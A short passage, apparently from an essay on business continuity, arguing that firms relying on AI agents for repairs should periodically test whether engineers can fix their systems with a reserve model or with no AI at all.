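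None of these measures would help if all AI became unavailable. Of the four areas that TechTarget says a resilience plan should cover, only the workforce could still function without any model. The *Echoes of AI* experiment tested developers without AI, but only on a program of about 2,500 lines. A firm could test its staff on its own code by having an engineer redo one of an agent's recent repairs with the reserve model, then a different one with no model. Doing this one day a month would take about 5% of the engineer's working time. A firm that tests only the switch from one model to another could pass every time and still have no one who can repair the system without AI.
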